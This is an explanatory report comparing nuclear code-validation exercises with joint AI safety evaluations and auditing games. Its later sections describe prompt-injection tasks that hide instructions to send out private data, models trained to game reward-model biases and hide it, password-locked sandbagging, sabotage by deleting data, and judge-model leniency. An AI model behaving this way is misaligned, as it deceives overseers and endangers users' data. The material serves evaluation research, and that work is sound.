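SAPIUM produced written advice but did not test it. CSNI launched ATRIUM in December 2021 to do that. Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin (2025) report in *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety* that 21 institutions from 11 countries took part in ATRIUM.

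The first exercise concerned the flow through a break, a separate effect that has troubled participants since the early standard problems. The participants agreed on criteria for judging experiments and on which sets of data represented the accident best and worst, but almost every team derived its ranges from a different list of experiments, and some gave no reason for their selection. GRS varied a single quantity, the flow itself, while KAERI varied 12 inputs. All four teams using the American code TRACE varied the same two multipliers, and one added two more. This overlap may only mean that the code offers those multipliers ready-made.

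In ATRIUM, only hierarchical methods reached the target of having 95% of the measurements fall inside the ranges. These methods let a multiplier's true value vary from test to test and estimate both its average and its scatter, whereas a simpler method assumes there is one true value that can be estimated more precisely with more data.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the multiplier really varies between tests with a standard deviation of 20%, and an analyst has 100 tests. The average is then known to within about

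$$\pm1.96\times\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{100}}\approx\pm4\%$$

An analyst who takes this as the uncertainty of the multiplier gets a range that covers only about 15% of the tests, and collecting more data makes the range even narrower. A hierarchical method would give a range of about ±39%, which covers 95% of the tests. Guidance that recommends hierarchical methods could therefore correct one common cause of overconfidence, whichever code the analyst uses.

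CEA's contribution shows how well such a method can do and which decisions it leaves to the analyst. CEA derived its ranges from 275 tests and then ran its code 93 times for each test. All but three of the measurements fell inside the resulting ranges, as did all those that CEA had set aside for validation. But the range for one multiplier, on the rate at which water flashes to steam, ran from 0.53 to 3.72, a factor of seven. CEA had also excluded tests with very short nozzles, which its code could not model well. It had a good reason to do so, since it had ranked these tests last for how well they represented the accident, and several other teams dropped them too. Still, removing the tests on which a code does worst makes its ranges narrower and its success rate higher, and the ranges provide no information about breaks that resemble a short nozzle.

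The second exercise covered heat transfer after the liquid film on the rods has broken down, and participants no longer agreed on which experiments were most representative. Four teams ranked data from the THTF facility as the least representative, three ranked it as the most representative, and one rated all the data equally. Participants chose different experiments, codes and modelling strategies, and got different results. Again, only hierarchical methods reached the 95% target. Ghione and colleagues conclude that the guidance reduces the role of expert judgement and forces experts to justify their choices, but that experience remains crucial.

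The evidence that guidance narrows the differences is therefore limited. The guidance seems to have helped participants agree on criteria, and on data when the physics was simple, but nobody has compared teams that followed it with teams that did not. The common list for Zion is also weak evidence, because the plant calculation differed from the LOFT one in other ways and some participants did not use the whole list.

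In a third exercise, participants applied the ranges from small tests to an intermediate-size break at LSTF, the whole facility used in the Uncertainty Methods Study. They discussed the results in November 2025 at ATRIUM's last meeting, when the final report was still in preparation, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*. PREMIUM's ranges had failed at this same step, when they were applied to a different facility from the experiments they were based on. If the new ranges contain the LSTF measurements about as often as they should without being very wide, that would be stronger evidence for the guidance than agreement among the analysts.

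## What a result allows a regulator to conclude

A good result in a standard problem is evidence about one code, used by one team, for one test. A regulator has to judge a full-size plant across many possible accidents, so the result alone is not enough to certify the code.

ISP-7 shows how much a test can differ from a reactor. French experimenters in Grenoble heated a single tube with 6.2 kW and let water rise inside it at a constant rate, at about three times atmospheric pressure. Nine institutions predicted the wall temperature at four heights, when water would wet each point, and how much water the steam would carry out of the top. In a reactor, the water rises between thousands of rods, and steam from the core pushes back against it, which affects the flooding rate. A plant calculation has to predict that rate, but the ISP-7 experimenters fixed it, so a code could predict the tube results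 accurately and still be wrong about a plant.

A code that does badly in the test may also predict a plant well. The RELAP4 formulas that failed in the tube came from bundles of rods, which resemble a reactor core more closely. The organisers wrote in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue that the results were "not representative" of the ability to predict plant behaviour, and this therefore applies to bad results as well as good ones.

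### Scale and cancelling errors

An integral test looks more like a plant, but it is much smaller. Designers of these facilities mostly use power-to-volume scaling, according to Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, a state-of-the-art report for CSNI. In its simplest form, they keep the plant's heights and timing and divide its volume and power by the same number $N$. A pipe of length $L$ then keeps its length, but its diameter $D$ shrinks by $\sqrt{N}$. The wall area per unit of water is

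$$\frac{\pi D L}{\pi D^2L/4}=\frac{4}{D}$$

so it grows by $\sqrt{N}$. That is a factor of about 7 at LOFT's volume ratio of 1/50 and about 45 at Semiscale's 1/2000. Real facilities depart from the rule in places, but small ones still store and lose too much heat through their walls. In the LOBI test that six teams calculated, about a third of the heating power escaped this way. A tall, thin vessel also leaves little room for the sideways flows that occur in a wide one.

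These distortions make cancelling errors more dangerous. Suppose a test facility has 1/712 of the plant's volume, and a code exaggerates the heat that the facility's walls release, which makes the calculated cladding temperature 40 K too high. The code also exaggerates how well water cools the rods, which makes the temperature 40 K too low. The errors cancel, so the calculated temperature matches the test exactly. If the first error is proportional to the wall area per unit of water, it shrinks to $40/\sqrt{712}$, or 1.5 K, in the plant. The second error stays at 40 K if the facility's rods are full size. The code would therefore predict a cladding temperature 38.5 K too low in the plant.

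An error can also be harmless in one accident and serious in another. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the American regulator, discussed this problem in a letter to the regulator's chairman, *Issues Associated With Industry-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (2001). The letter reports that Novak Zuber, then on the regulator's staff, examined RELAP4 in 1974 and concluded that its momentum equation was wrong. Nobody corrected it at the time because it seemed to have little effect on the peak cladding temperature in a large-break LOCA. The committee adds that people did not understand the consequences well as they put codes to wider uses.

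Even within one accident, whether a code's error matters can depend on the safety criterion. In one experiment on boiling in the core, analysts could reproduce the swelling of the steam-water mixture only by changing the friction between steam and water in the code by a factor of five. The error affected peak cladding temperature less than the size of that change suggests. But it could change a regulator's conclusion if the safety criterion required the mixture to cover the whole core.

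### Counterpart tests

One remedy is to run the same accident at several scales. In a counterpart test, experimenters at different facilities match the pressures, temperatures and flow conditions. They also scale the break and the emergency injection to the size of each facility, and time the operators' actions by the same criteria. In the invented example, the first error would be only about 10 K in a counterpart test at 1/48 scale, while the second would still be 40 K. The calculated temperature would then be 30 K too low, revealing that the two errors had been cancelling.

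Experimenters have done this for a small-break LOCA at five facilities, ranging in scale from LOBI at 1/712 by volume to the Japanese LSTF at 1/48. Bestion and colleagues report that the overall results were similar, which supports the scaling rules. But all five facilities kept the plant's full height, so they share the distortions of tall, thin vessels. Their volumes also differ by only a factor of 15, and the plant is 48 times larger than LSTF.

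ISP-8 used one test from such a pair, a Semiscale test that was the counterpart of a LOFT test. The experimenters increased the resistance of the steam generator to make the two more comparable. Participants calculated only the Semiscale test, so the exercise did not show whether their errors would change with the size of the facility. Showing that would require the same teams to calculate both tests with the same code version and nodalisation rules.

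Mascari and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that the accuracy of codes "may not depend upon the scale" of the experiment. If errors stay about the same from the smallest facility to the largest, it is more reasonable to expect similar errors in the plant. But this is still an extrapolation, and a process that matters only at full size would not show up in the trend. Engineers can avoid extrapolating for some processes. The German UPTF facility reproduced parts of a reactor at full scale, so engineers could study flows in several directions within those parts.

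### Validation matrices and plant calculations

Any single test covers only a few phenomena, so specialists combine many tests in a validation matrix. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Integral Test Facility Validation Matrix for the Assessment of Thermal-Hydraulic codes* (1996) describes how they build one. They identify the main physical phenomena in each type of accident, find facilities that can reproduce them, and select experiments. A developer can then see which phenomena the code has been tested on, and a regulator can see the gaps. Tests from standard problems are important entries in these matrices.

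CSNI's first matrix, published in 1987, favoured integral tests. Its designers assumed that code developers would already have made enough comparisons with separate effects tests. Aksan says in a training lecture (IAEA-ICTP, 2007) that this assumption "proved unrealistic" and that such comparisons have to continue. Without them, errors that cancel in an integral test can go unnoticed.

A matrix also depends on old data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's data bank warns users of the *CSNI Code Validation Matrix* that some experimental data are missing. In 2001, ACRS heard that parts of the American data were lost or unavailable, in some cases because computer storage methods had changed.

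The last step is a full-size calculation. BEMUSE participants did one for the Zion plant after working on LOFT, but they had no measurements to compare it with. Kv-scaling provides a partial check. The analyst scales the measured conditions of a small test up to plant size and runs the code with the plant's nodalisation. If the phenomena seen in the test do not appear, the analyst looks for the reason, which may be a fault in the nodalisation or a real effect of size. The method can therefore reveal mistakes in the plant model, but it cannot confirm the calculated temperatures.

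### How the results enter licensing

For decades, regulators dealt with uncertain codes by requiring pessimistic assumptions. The American rules known as Appendix K, for example, make analysts assume 20% more decay heat than the standard of the time gave. The alternative is a best-estimate calculation with a stated uncertainty.

The difference can be worth a lot to a plant's owner. Suppose the limit on cladding temperature is 1,473 K and a pessimistic calculation gives 1,440 K, which leaves a margin of 33 K. A best-estimate calculation of the same accident might give 1,150 K with an upper bound of 1,300 K, which leaves 173 K. The owner could then ask to run the reactor at higher power. In 2001 the American regulator was receiving requests for power increases of around 20%.

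But the new method relies more on the code. If the best estimate is 200 K too low, the true temperature is 1,350 K. The pessimistic calculation would have covered this, while the upper bound of 1,300 K does not. If the owner had used up the 173 K by raising the power, the cladding could exceed the limit.

Specialists at a CSNI workshop in Barcelona in 2000 supported only a "cautious introduction" of best-estimate methods in licensing, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Advanced Thermal-hydraulic and Neutronic Codes* (2001). They also wanted quality assurance to control the user effect and build confidence in the organisation doing a calculation. CSNI's specialists on scaling, Bestion and colleagues, were even warier about how people might read their conclusions, and wrote "safety review" instead of "licensing".

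ACRS holds that a regulator cannot approve a code in advance for every use. The applicant has to show that the tests cover the conditions of the accident in question, and to quantify the code's bias and uncertainty for the results that matter. The committee found that some applicants submitted few or no comparisons between code predictions and test results. One applicant compared its predictions with only a few results from a single LOFT test, and did not explain why it had chosen that test or left out the other results. The committee called this kind of assessment one of the weakest links in the regulator's review.

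A standard problem is useful to a regulator because the applicant does not choose the test or the quantities to be compared. If the exercise was blind, the applicant's analysts also could not tune their model to the measurements. A regulator could reasonably give such a result more weight than a comparison the applicant selected, provided that the plant calculation used the same code version and similar nodalisation rules.

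The committee also wanted the regulator's staff to run the applicants' codes themselves, a practice that had begun about two years earlier. The staff can then try other assumptions, look for conditions in which a code fails, and check that it does what its documentation describes. The committee recommended that the regulator keep its own code too, but warned that this code would be less independent if it shared its basic assumptions with the applicant's, which is a risk because many codes descend from the RELAP series.

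### What changed after the exercises

Some exercises led to changes in codes, as ISP-45 did between its blind and open phases. After ISP-6, the organisers recommended developing models that let steam and water have different temperatures. Later codes have such models, but developers also had other reasons to add them. Nobody can say how much the standard problems contributed.

There is better evidence that exercises led to new experiments, such as those for ISP-47. The participants in CASP 2 asked for a test in the larger HDR containment, and ISP-16 used HDR soon afterwards. HDR had about a sixth of the volume of a commercial containment, compared with a hundredth for the model in CASP 2. The participants had asked for a release of hot water, but ISP-16 simulated a broken steam line. The organisers still considered the exercise an important step towards applying the codes to full-size plants.

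Regulatory requirements that came from a single exercise are much harder to find. The catalogue has headings for findings and recommendations but none for regulatory consequences. Proposers state on CSNI's current form who will use the results, but the rules do not require anyone to report later whether those users did.

The experiments themselves have a clearer record. ACRS credits LOFT and similar facilities with largely confirming the decisions behind rules like Appendix K. Theory alone could not give enough confidence in the AP600, a Westinghouse design with passive safety systems, so it needed new tests at several facilities, including a scaled model at Oregon State University. Neither case shows that an international comparison of calculations was decisive.

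### Criticisms of the exercises

According to CSNI's own rules, standard problems require "a considerable expenditure of resources", and the timetable in those rules allows about two years. A regulator with an application to decide may not be able to wait that long. The time needed varies a lot, however, as ISP-12 took nine months with eight institutions and the containment exercise ISP-47 took years. Much of the value also comes later, when developers reuse the data, so the delay matters less to a regulator who consults a validation matrix than to one who needs a new test.

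Participants are also self-selected. Confident teams may be more willing to join a blind exercise, which would make codes look better than they are in ordinary use, but beginners may also join to learn, which would make codes look worse. The number of participants can also fall between phases. In ISP-7, nine institutions made predictions and only four submitted calculations after the test. CSNI has good reason to let anyone join, since the exercises exist partly to train users, but this means a regulator should not treat the spread in an exercise as the uncertainty of a licensing calculation, for which the applicant's own record is more relevant.

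Another complaint is that organisers rarely rank participants or say who did badly. The catalogue mostly reports what "most" participants achieved. The published scores for ISP-50 do identify the organisations, but CSNI does not turn such scores into a pass or fail. Institutions take part voluntarily and might stay away if a poor result could damage them. Rankings also depend on the chosen quantities, as KAERI's first place in BEMUSE did. These are good reasons not to publish rankings, but a regulator can still ask an applicant to explain a bad result. ACRS, which advises the US nuclear regulator, found algebraic errors and garbled equations in the documentation of codes under review. It did not identify the submissions, saying only that "no code was without some of them".

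The most serious criticism is that little may happen when results diverge. ISP-3's participants recommended repeating the exercise, but the catalogue lists no repeat. Participants in CASP 3, a small Australian containment test, disagreed about whether the exercise had been worthwhile. In ISP-15, possible errors in the initial conditions remained unresolved. The catalogue gives no recommendation for eight of the first 19 exercises, counting the three containment problems.

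The post-ISP analysis in the 2004 rules addresses part of this, but it depends on volunteers, and many of the participants in ISP-45 lacked the staff or time. CSNI does return to difficult subjects, sometimes after decades. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *WGAMA ISP-53* describes a new exercise on reflooding, the subject of ISP-7. Participants calculate four tests from the French COAL facility, which use bundles of 49 full-length heated rods. Some of the rods have swollen sections that narrow the water's path, as overheated fuel could in a plant.

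## What joint AI safety tests have found about differences between evaluators

Government institutes have published three joint tests of AI models since 2024. They found user effects in the first, when three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics questions and got scores more than five percentage points apart. The basic difference from a standard problem is that nuclear analysts use a code to predict an experiment, whereas AI evaluators measure the model itself, with their test set-up as the instrument.

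### How an AI safety test works

These exercises test large language models, programs that take in text (the prompt) and produce more text in small fragments called tokens. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report how many of its responses are correct or acceptable. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or breaking into a practice computer system. Safeguard tests measure how it responds to requests for harmful help.

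Scoring is simple if every question has one right answer. A short program called a parser finds the answer in the model's reply and compares it with an answer key. To score free-form replies, evaluators use either human readers or another language model as a judge, which is given written criteria in its prompt.

The score also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. They decide whether to show the model solved examples, whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and how many tokens to allow. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Some tests involve an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. For these tests, evaluators also write the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. These choices, like a nodalisation, can differ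 between competent teams, and each can change the result.

### Three institutes and one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

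The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its pilot exercise in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, so they could be fairly sure they were testing the same thing. They chose easy public benchmarks to learn about the process of joint testing. The table shows the published results for two of these benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

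| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0) | Prompting in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. To find out why their scores still differed, the teams shared their code and read the model's replies together. The causes were the parsers, which extract the answer from each reply, and the token limits, which cap the reply's length. For example, a parser that takes the last number in a reply records 1 instead of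 18 when the reply ends "she earns $18 in 1 day". If the token limit is too low, the reply breaks off before the answer.

The correction raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, reducing the share of wrong answers from 10.1% to 3.8%. More than three fifths of the model's apparent mistakes had therefore come from the test.

A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores, or about 21 of the 1,319 questions in the standard GSM8K test. The published margins match the standard error for a test of that length:

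$$\sqrt{\frac{0.948\times0.052}{1319}}\approx0.6\%$$

This describes how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. If both institutes used the full standard test, the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. The gap might come from the British team's different examples or from randomness in the model's output.

The reading test asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. Its score, called F1, combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that belong there) with recall (the share of the correct words that appear in it):

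$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If the answer key has "William of Normandy" and the model answers "Duke William of Normandy", precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86. The benchmark's score is the average F1 over all questions, multiplied by 100.

Here the institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, so debugging would not have made their scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 agree. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is the best guide of the three to what the model can do with help. The British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The teams changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the reasoning or the instructions contributed to the differences.

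Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages, so it provides no comparison between evaluators. The network suggested that future participants record their plans before testing and agree on how to report negative results.

### When the judge is also a model

The second exercise, from February 2025, tested safeguards, for which there is no answer key. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the participating institutes then checked its verdicts.

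The judge and the human reviewers disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common kind of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it. These rates seem to include disagreements about whether a response counted as a refusal. The French reviewers disagreed with the judge about acceptability in only 3% of cases, but about refusals in 8%.

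Japan published a fuller comparison for 400 responses from one of the models.

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 |

The judge agreed with the people in 90% of cases, but it missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable responses, which halved the model's apparent failure rate from 20% to 10%. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable responses.

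Cohen's kappa is a better measure here because it corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. Because most responses were acceptable, two reviewers who gave the same numbers of each verdict at random would agree on a proportion $p_e$ of about 0.74. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.62. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reported a similar kappa of 0.64 when 18 bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 responses. It rose to 0.67 when near misses counted as partial agreement, which suggests that many disagreements were about borderline cases. In the Japanese data, though, all the errors about acceptability went in the same direction, so a larger sample would not average them out.

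The human annotators were not a perfect reference either. They could see the judge's verdict and which model had produced the response, which probably made them agree with the judge more often. Telugu had only one annotator. French and English annotators sometimes judged similar responses differently, and one prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem was harmless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired.

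Translation could also change what a prompt asked for. One prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting in English and to "copy" it in Malay. A difference between the two responses might be mistaken for a weaker safeguard in one language, when the wording of the test caused it.

The third exercise, from July 2025, moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to send out private data. Two judge models and human annotators assessed the full record of each agent's actions.

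UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the people more often than in the second exercise, in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The rates by language ranged from 15% to 41%. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and a judge classified the request as innocent. Long records of an agent's actions are harder to assess than single replies, but the models and tasks also differed from those in the second exercise, so the comparison is loose. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet, so the earlier figures may have been too low.

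Errors of this size can easily be larger than the differences evaluators are looking for. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ±8 points even before judging errors. If a judge disagreed with people in 23% of cases, always by being more lenient, the measured pass rate would be 63%. In practice, the judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter for Mandarin Chinese.

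### Settings and broken test environments

The cybersecurity half of the third exercise examined the test set-up directly. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, called E and F, on puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The Cybench benchmark has 40 professional-level tasks, and the InterCode benchmark has 79 mostly easier ones. The institutes started from a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They divided the variations among themselves and generally changed one setting at a time. The work is therefore a sensitivity study, like the one in BEMUSE, and does not show how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had chosen its own baseline.

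Most of the changes mattered little compared with the choice of benchmark. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes for Model E, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Removing a tool also had little effect, partly because the programs behind the tools were still installed and the agents found other ways to run them. More capable models might make better use of extra tokens, so these results may not apply to them.

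Temperature was an exception, because Model E did worse at higher settings while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, but the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues consistently identifies Model E as the one that did worse. Outsiders cannot repeat the test to check which is right, because the organisers did not name the models.

Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than any of these settings. A keyword search of the InterCode records found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the prompt referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed all ten attempts.

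A rough upper bound shows what was at stake. In runs at a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode attempts and Model F 56.5%. If every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, the scores would have been

$$\begin{aligned}E&:\ 67.5+0.13\times32.5\approx72\%\\F&:\ 56.5+0.40\times43.5\approx74\%\end{aligned}$$

and Model F would have come out ahead. The true effect was surely smaller, because agents could often get around the faults and a word like "timeout" may only mean that an agent's own program was slow. But without checking the failed attempts, nobody can be sure that the ranking reflects the models.

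The agents also sometimes produced text indicating that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Unlike a steam pipe, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, a model may respond differently when the prompt looks like a test.

### Question format and scaffolds

A larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), has since examined how the set-up changes measured safety. Gringras tested six leading models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses. Gringras registered the plan in advance, which leaves less room to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

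Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

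The test format itself has a large effect on scores. In a separate experiment with 4,400 responses, removing the answer options raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones. The scoring method could also change the conclusions. If Gringras had detected refusals with a keyword search instead of a judge model, the search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

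There were also large differences between models that the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who tested only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software and also tested that model, but the map-reduce result held up without Opus 4.6. The study shows how sensitive the scores are to one researcher's changes to a single set-up. Independent evaluators might differ by more or less than this.

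### Consistency and accuracy

The pilot most resembles a round robin among CSNI's three types of comparison, because several institutes examined the same object. In a round robin such as PISC, the organisers eventually cut the steel open to check the results, but nobody could do the equivalent for Llama. Evaluators can use the answer key to mark each answer, but not to work out what the model's overall score should have been under the best set-up or a typical one. A score published by the developer would not resolve this, because it comes from one more set-up.

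The institutes therefore had no withheld reference result, so their agreement after debugging shows that their set-ups were consistent but not that their scores were accurate. If all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have agreed from the start. There is still good reason to think that Singapore's corrected score is more accurate than its first, because a reply that breaks off too early is a fault whatever scores the other institutes got. Adding up the water in ISP-5 exposed an error in the same way.

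In the multilingual exercise, the human verdicts served as a reference for the judge, but they were imperfect and not independent of the judge. None of the three exercises was a standard problem. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* does withhold its reference results. Teams predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and the organisers score the predictions against unreleased responses.

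The three exercises also contain very few direct comparisons between evaluators. The pilot had three teams and two shared benchmarks, while ISP-27 alone had 28 blind calculations. For the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the participants agreed at the outset on prompting for the cybersecurity tests, which saved time. This was sensible, but it meant the exercise could not show how much their own choices would have differed. Japan and Australia did repeat the safeguard tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese with slightly different computing arrangements. Separately, the organisers ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged these runs consistent enough to base their analysis on a single run per language.

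### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Comparisons are lacking partly because a few institutes did most of the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to record what each of the ten members had done. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three. Australia ran tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third.

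Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Both translated prompts, annotated responses and wrote analyses, and Kenya also designed ten fraud tasks for the third exercise. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The reports may omit some of the participants' work, and they do not record whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Membership also does not show all the sources of expertise. For the second exercise, Australia drew on five outside research groups and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

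This division of labour is efficient, but it makes the lead institute's errors harder to find. If one institute writes the judge's prompt and runs every test, a fault in the prompt affects all the results, as a fault in a ready-made input deck would. People who know the language can still catch some of these faults. In the third exercise, human annotators were needed to show that the judges were generally least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

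### The 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Much of its advice would have helped in the exercises. It recommends that evaluators start with small runs, keep full records of the model's and the judge's output, read the transcripts of failed attempts, and compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample.

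According to the document, evaluators should score all outputs in the same way but may adapt the prompts if they want to know the most a model can do. This addresses the disagreement in the reading test by making the choice of prompt depend on the test's purpose. Two evaluators with the same purpose could still write prompts of different quality.

Evaluators who tune their prompts should use separate questions for the final score, for the same reason that nuclear safety uses blind exercises. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80% with each prompt. Each measured score has a standard error of four points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 87% by luck alone. On fresh questions, the same prompt would score around 80%. The document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the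 final evaluation.

However, it covers only existing automated tests, most of them capability tests, and leaves out safeguard testing, agents and the interpretation of results. The second and third exercises were mostly about safeguards and agents, so evaluators have to look elsewhere for detailed guidance on what caused the most trouble in those exercises.

The network plans to write more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A fourth joint exercise does not seem to have appeared. Adan and colleagues looked for published exercises up to October 2026 and found only the first three.

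## How a standard problem for AI safety evaluation could be run

An AI exercise modelled on the nuclear ones needs a reference result that the organisers know and the participants do not, which the institutes' joint tests lacked. Existing proposals cover other parts of the exercise. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a test report should contain, including the exact model version, the elicitation and the number of runs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for a programme to accredit auditors and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. A shared problem with a known answer would help such a body tell good auditors from bad ones. Except where a source is named, the design that follows is an inference from the nuclear record, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

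Most of the nuclear steps have an obvious counterpart.

| Nuclear step | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an experiment | Choose a model and a property to test | Every team can have an exact copy of the model |
| Write the specification | State the access, time, tools and situations covered | Elicitation replaces nodalisation |
| Withhold the measurements | Withhold the property or its measured frequency | Publication can spoil the problem for later use |
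| Submit calculations | Register predictions with ranges | Teams can test the model as well as predict |
| Compare with the measurements | Compare with the reference result | Somebody has to create the reference |
| Find out why answers differ | Exchange logs and rerun each other's tests | Reruns are cheap |

AI evaluators can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and repeat a test thousands of times on the same weights. This is an advantage over ISP-13, whose participants could not rerun the LOFT test. The hard step is establishing the reference result, which could be a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model, the outcome of a trial with people, or the model's behaviour after release.

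### Planted behaviours and auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave badly in a specific way, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the first team did. The first team knows the answer, so the organisers can mark the second team's conclusions.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. AI models are often trained using a reward model, a separate program that scores their answers. A reward model can have biases, such as scoring answers higher when they end with film recommendations. Anthropic trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective.

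The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder by adding decoy models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how builders at the institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they did worse on some tests than they could, and a password in the prompt restored their full performance. The builders gave the other three harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A referee enforced the rules and judged the auditors' evidence.

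In January 2026 Anthropic tested its own checks for new models, as described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict.

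| Game | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four teams | Three teams detected the hidden objective |
| UK institute, first phase | One team, 160 person-hours | One of five models classified correctly |
| UK institute, second phase | Same team, 80 more person-hours, allowed to train the models | Two of five models classified correctly |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | One researcher with an automated auditor | Five of five models classified correctly |

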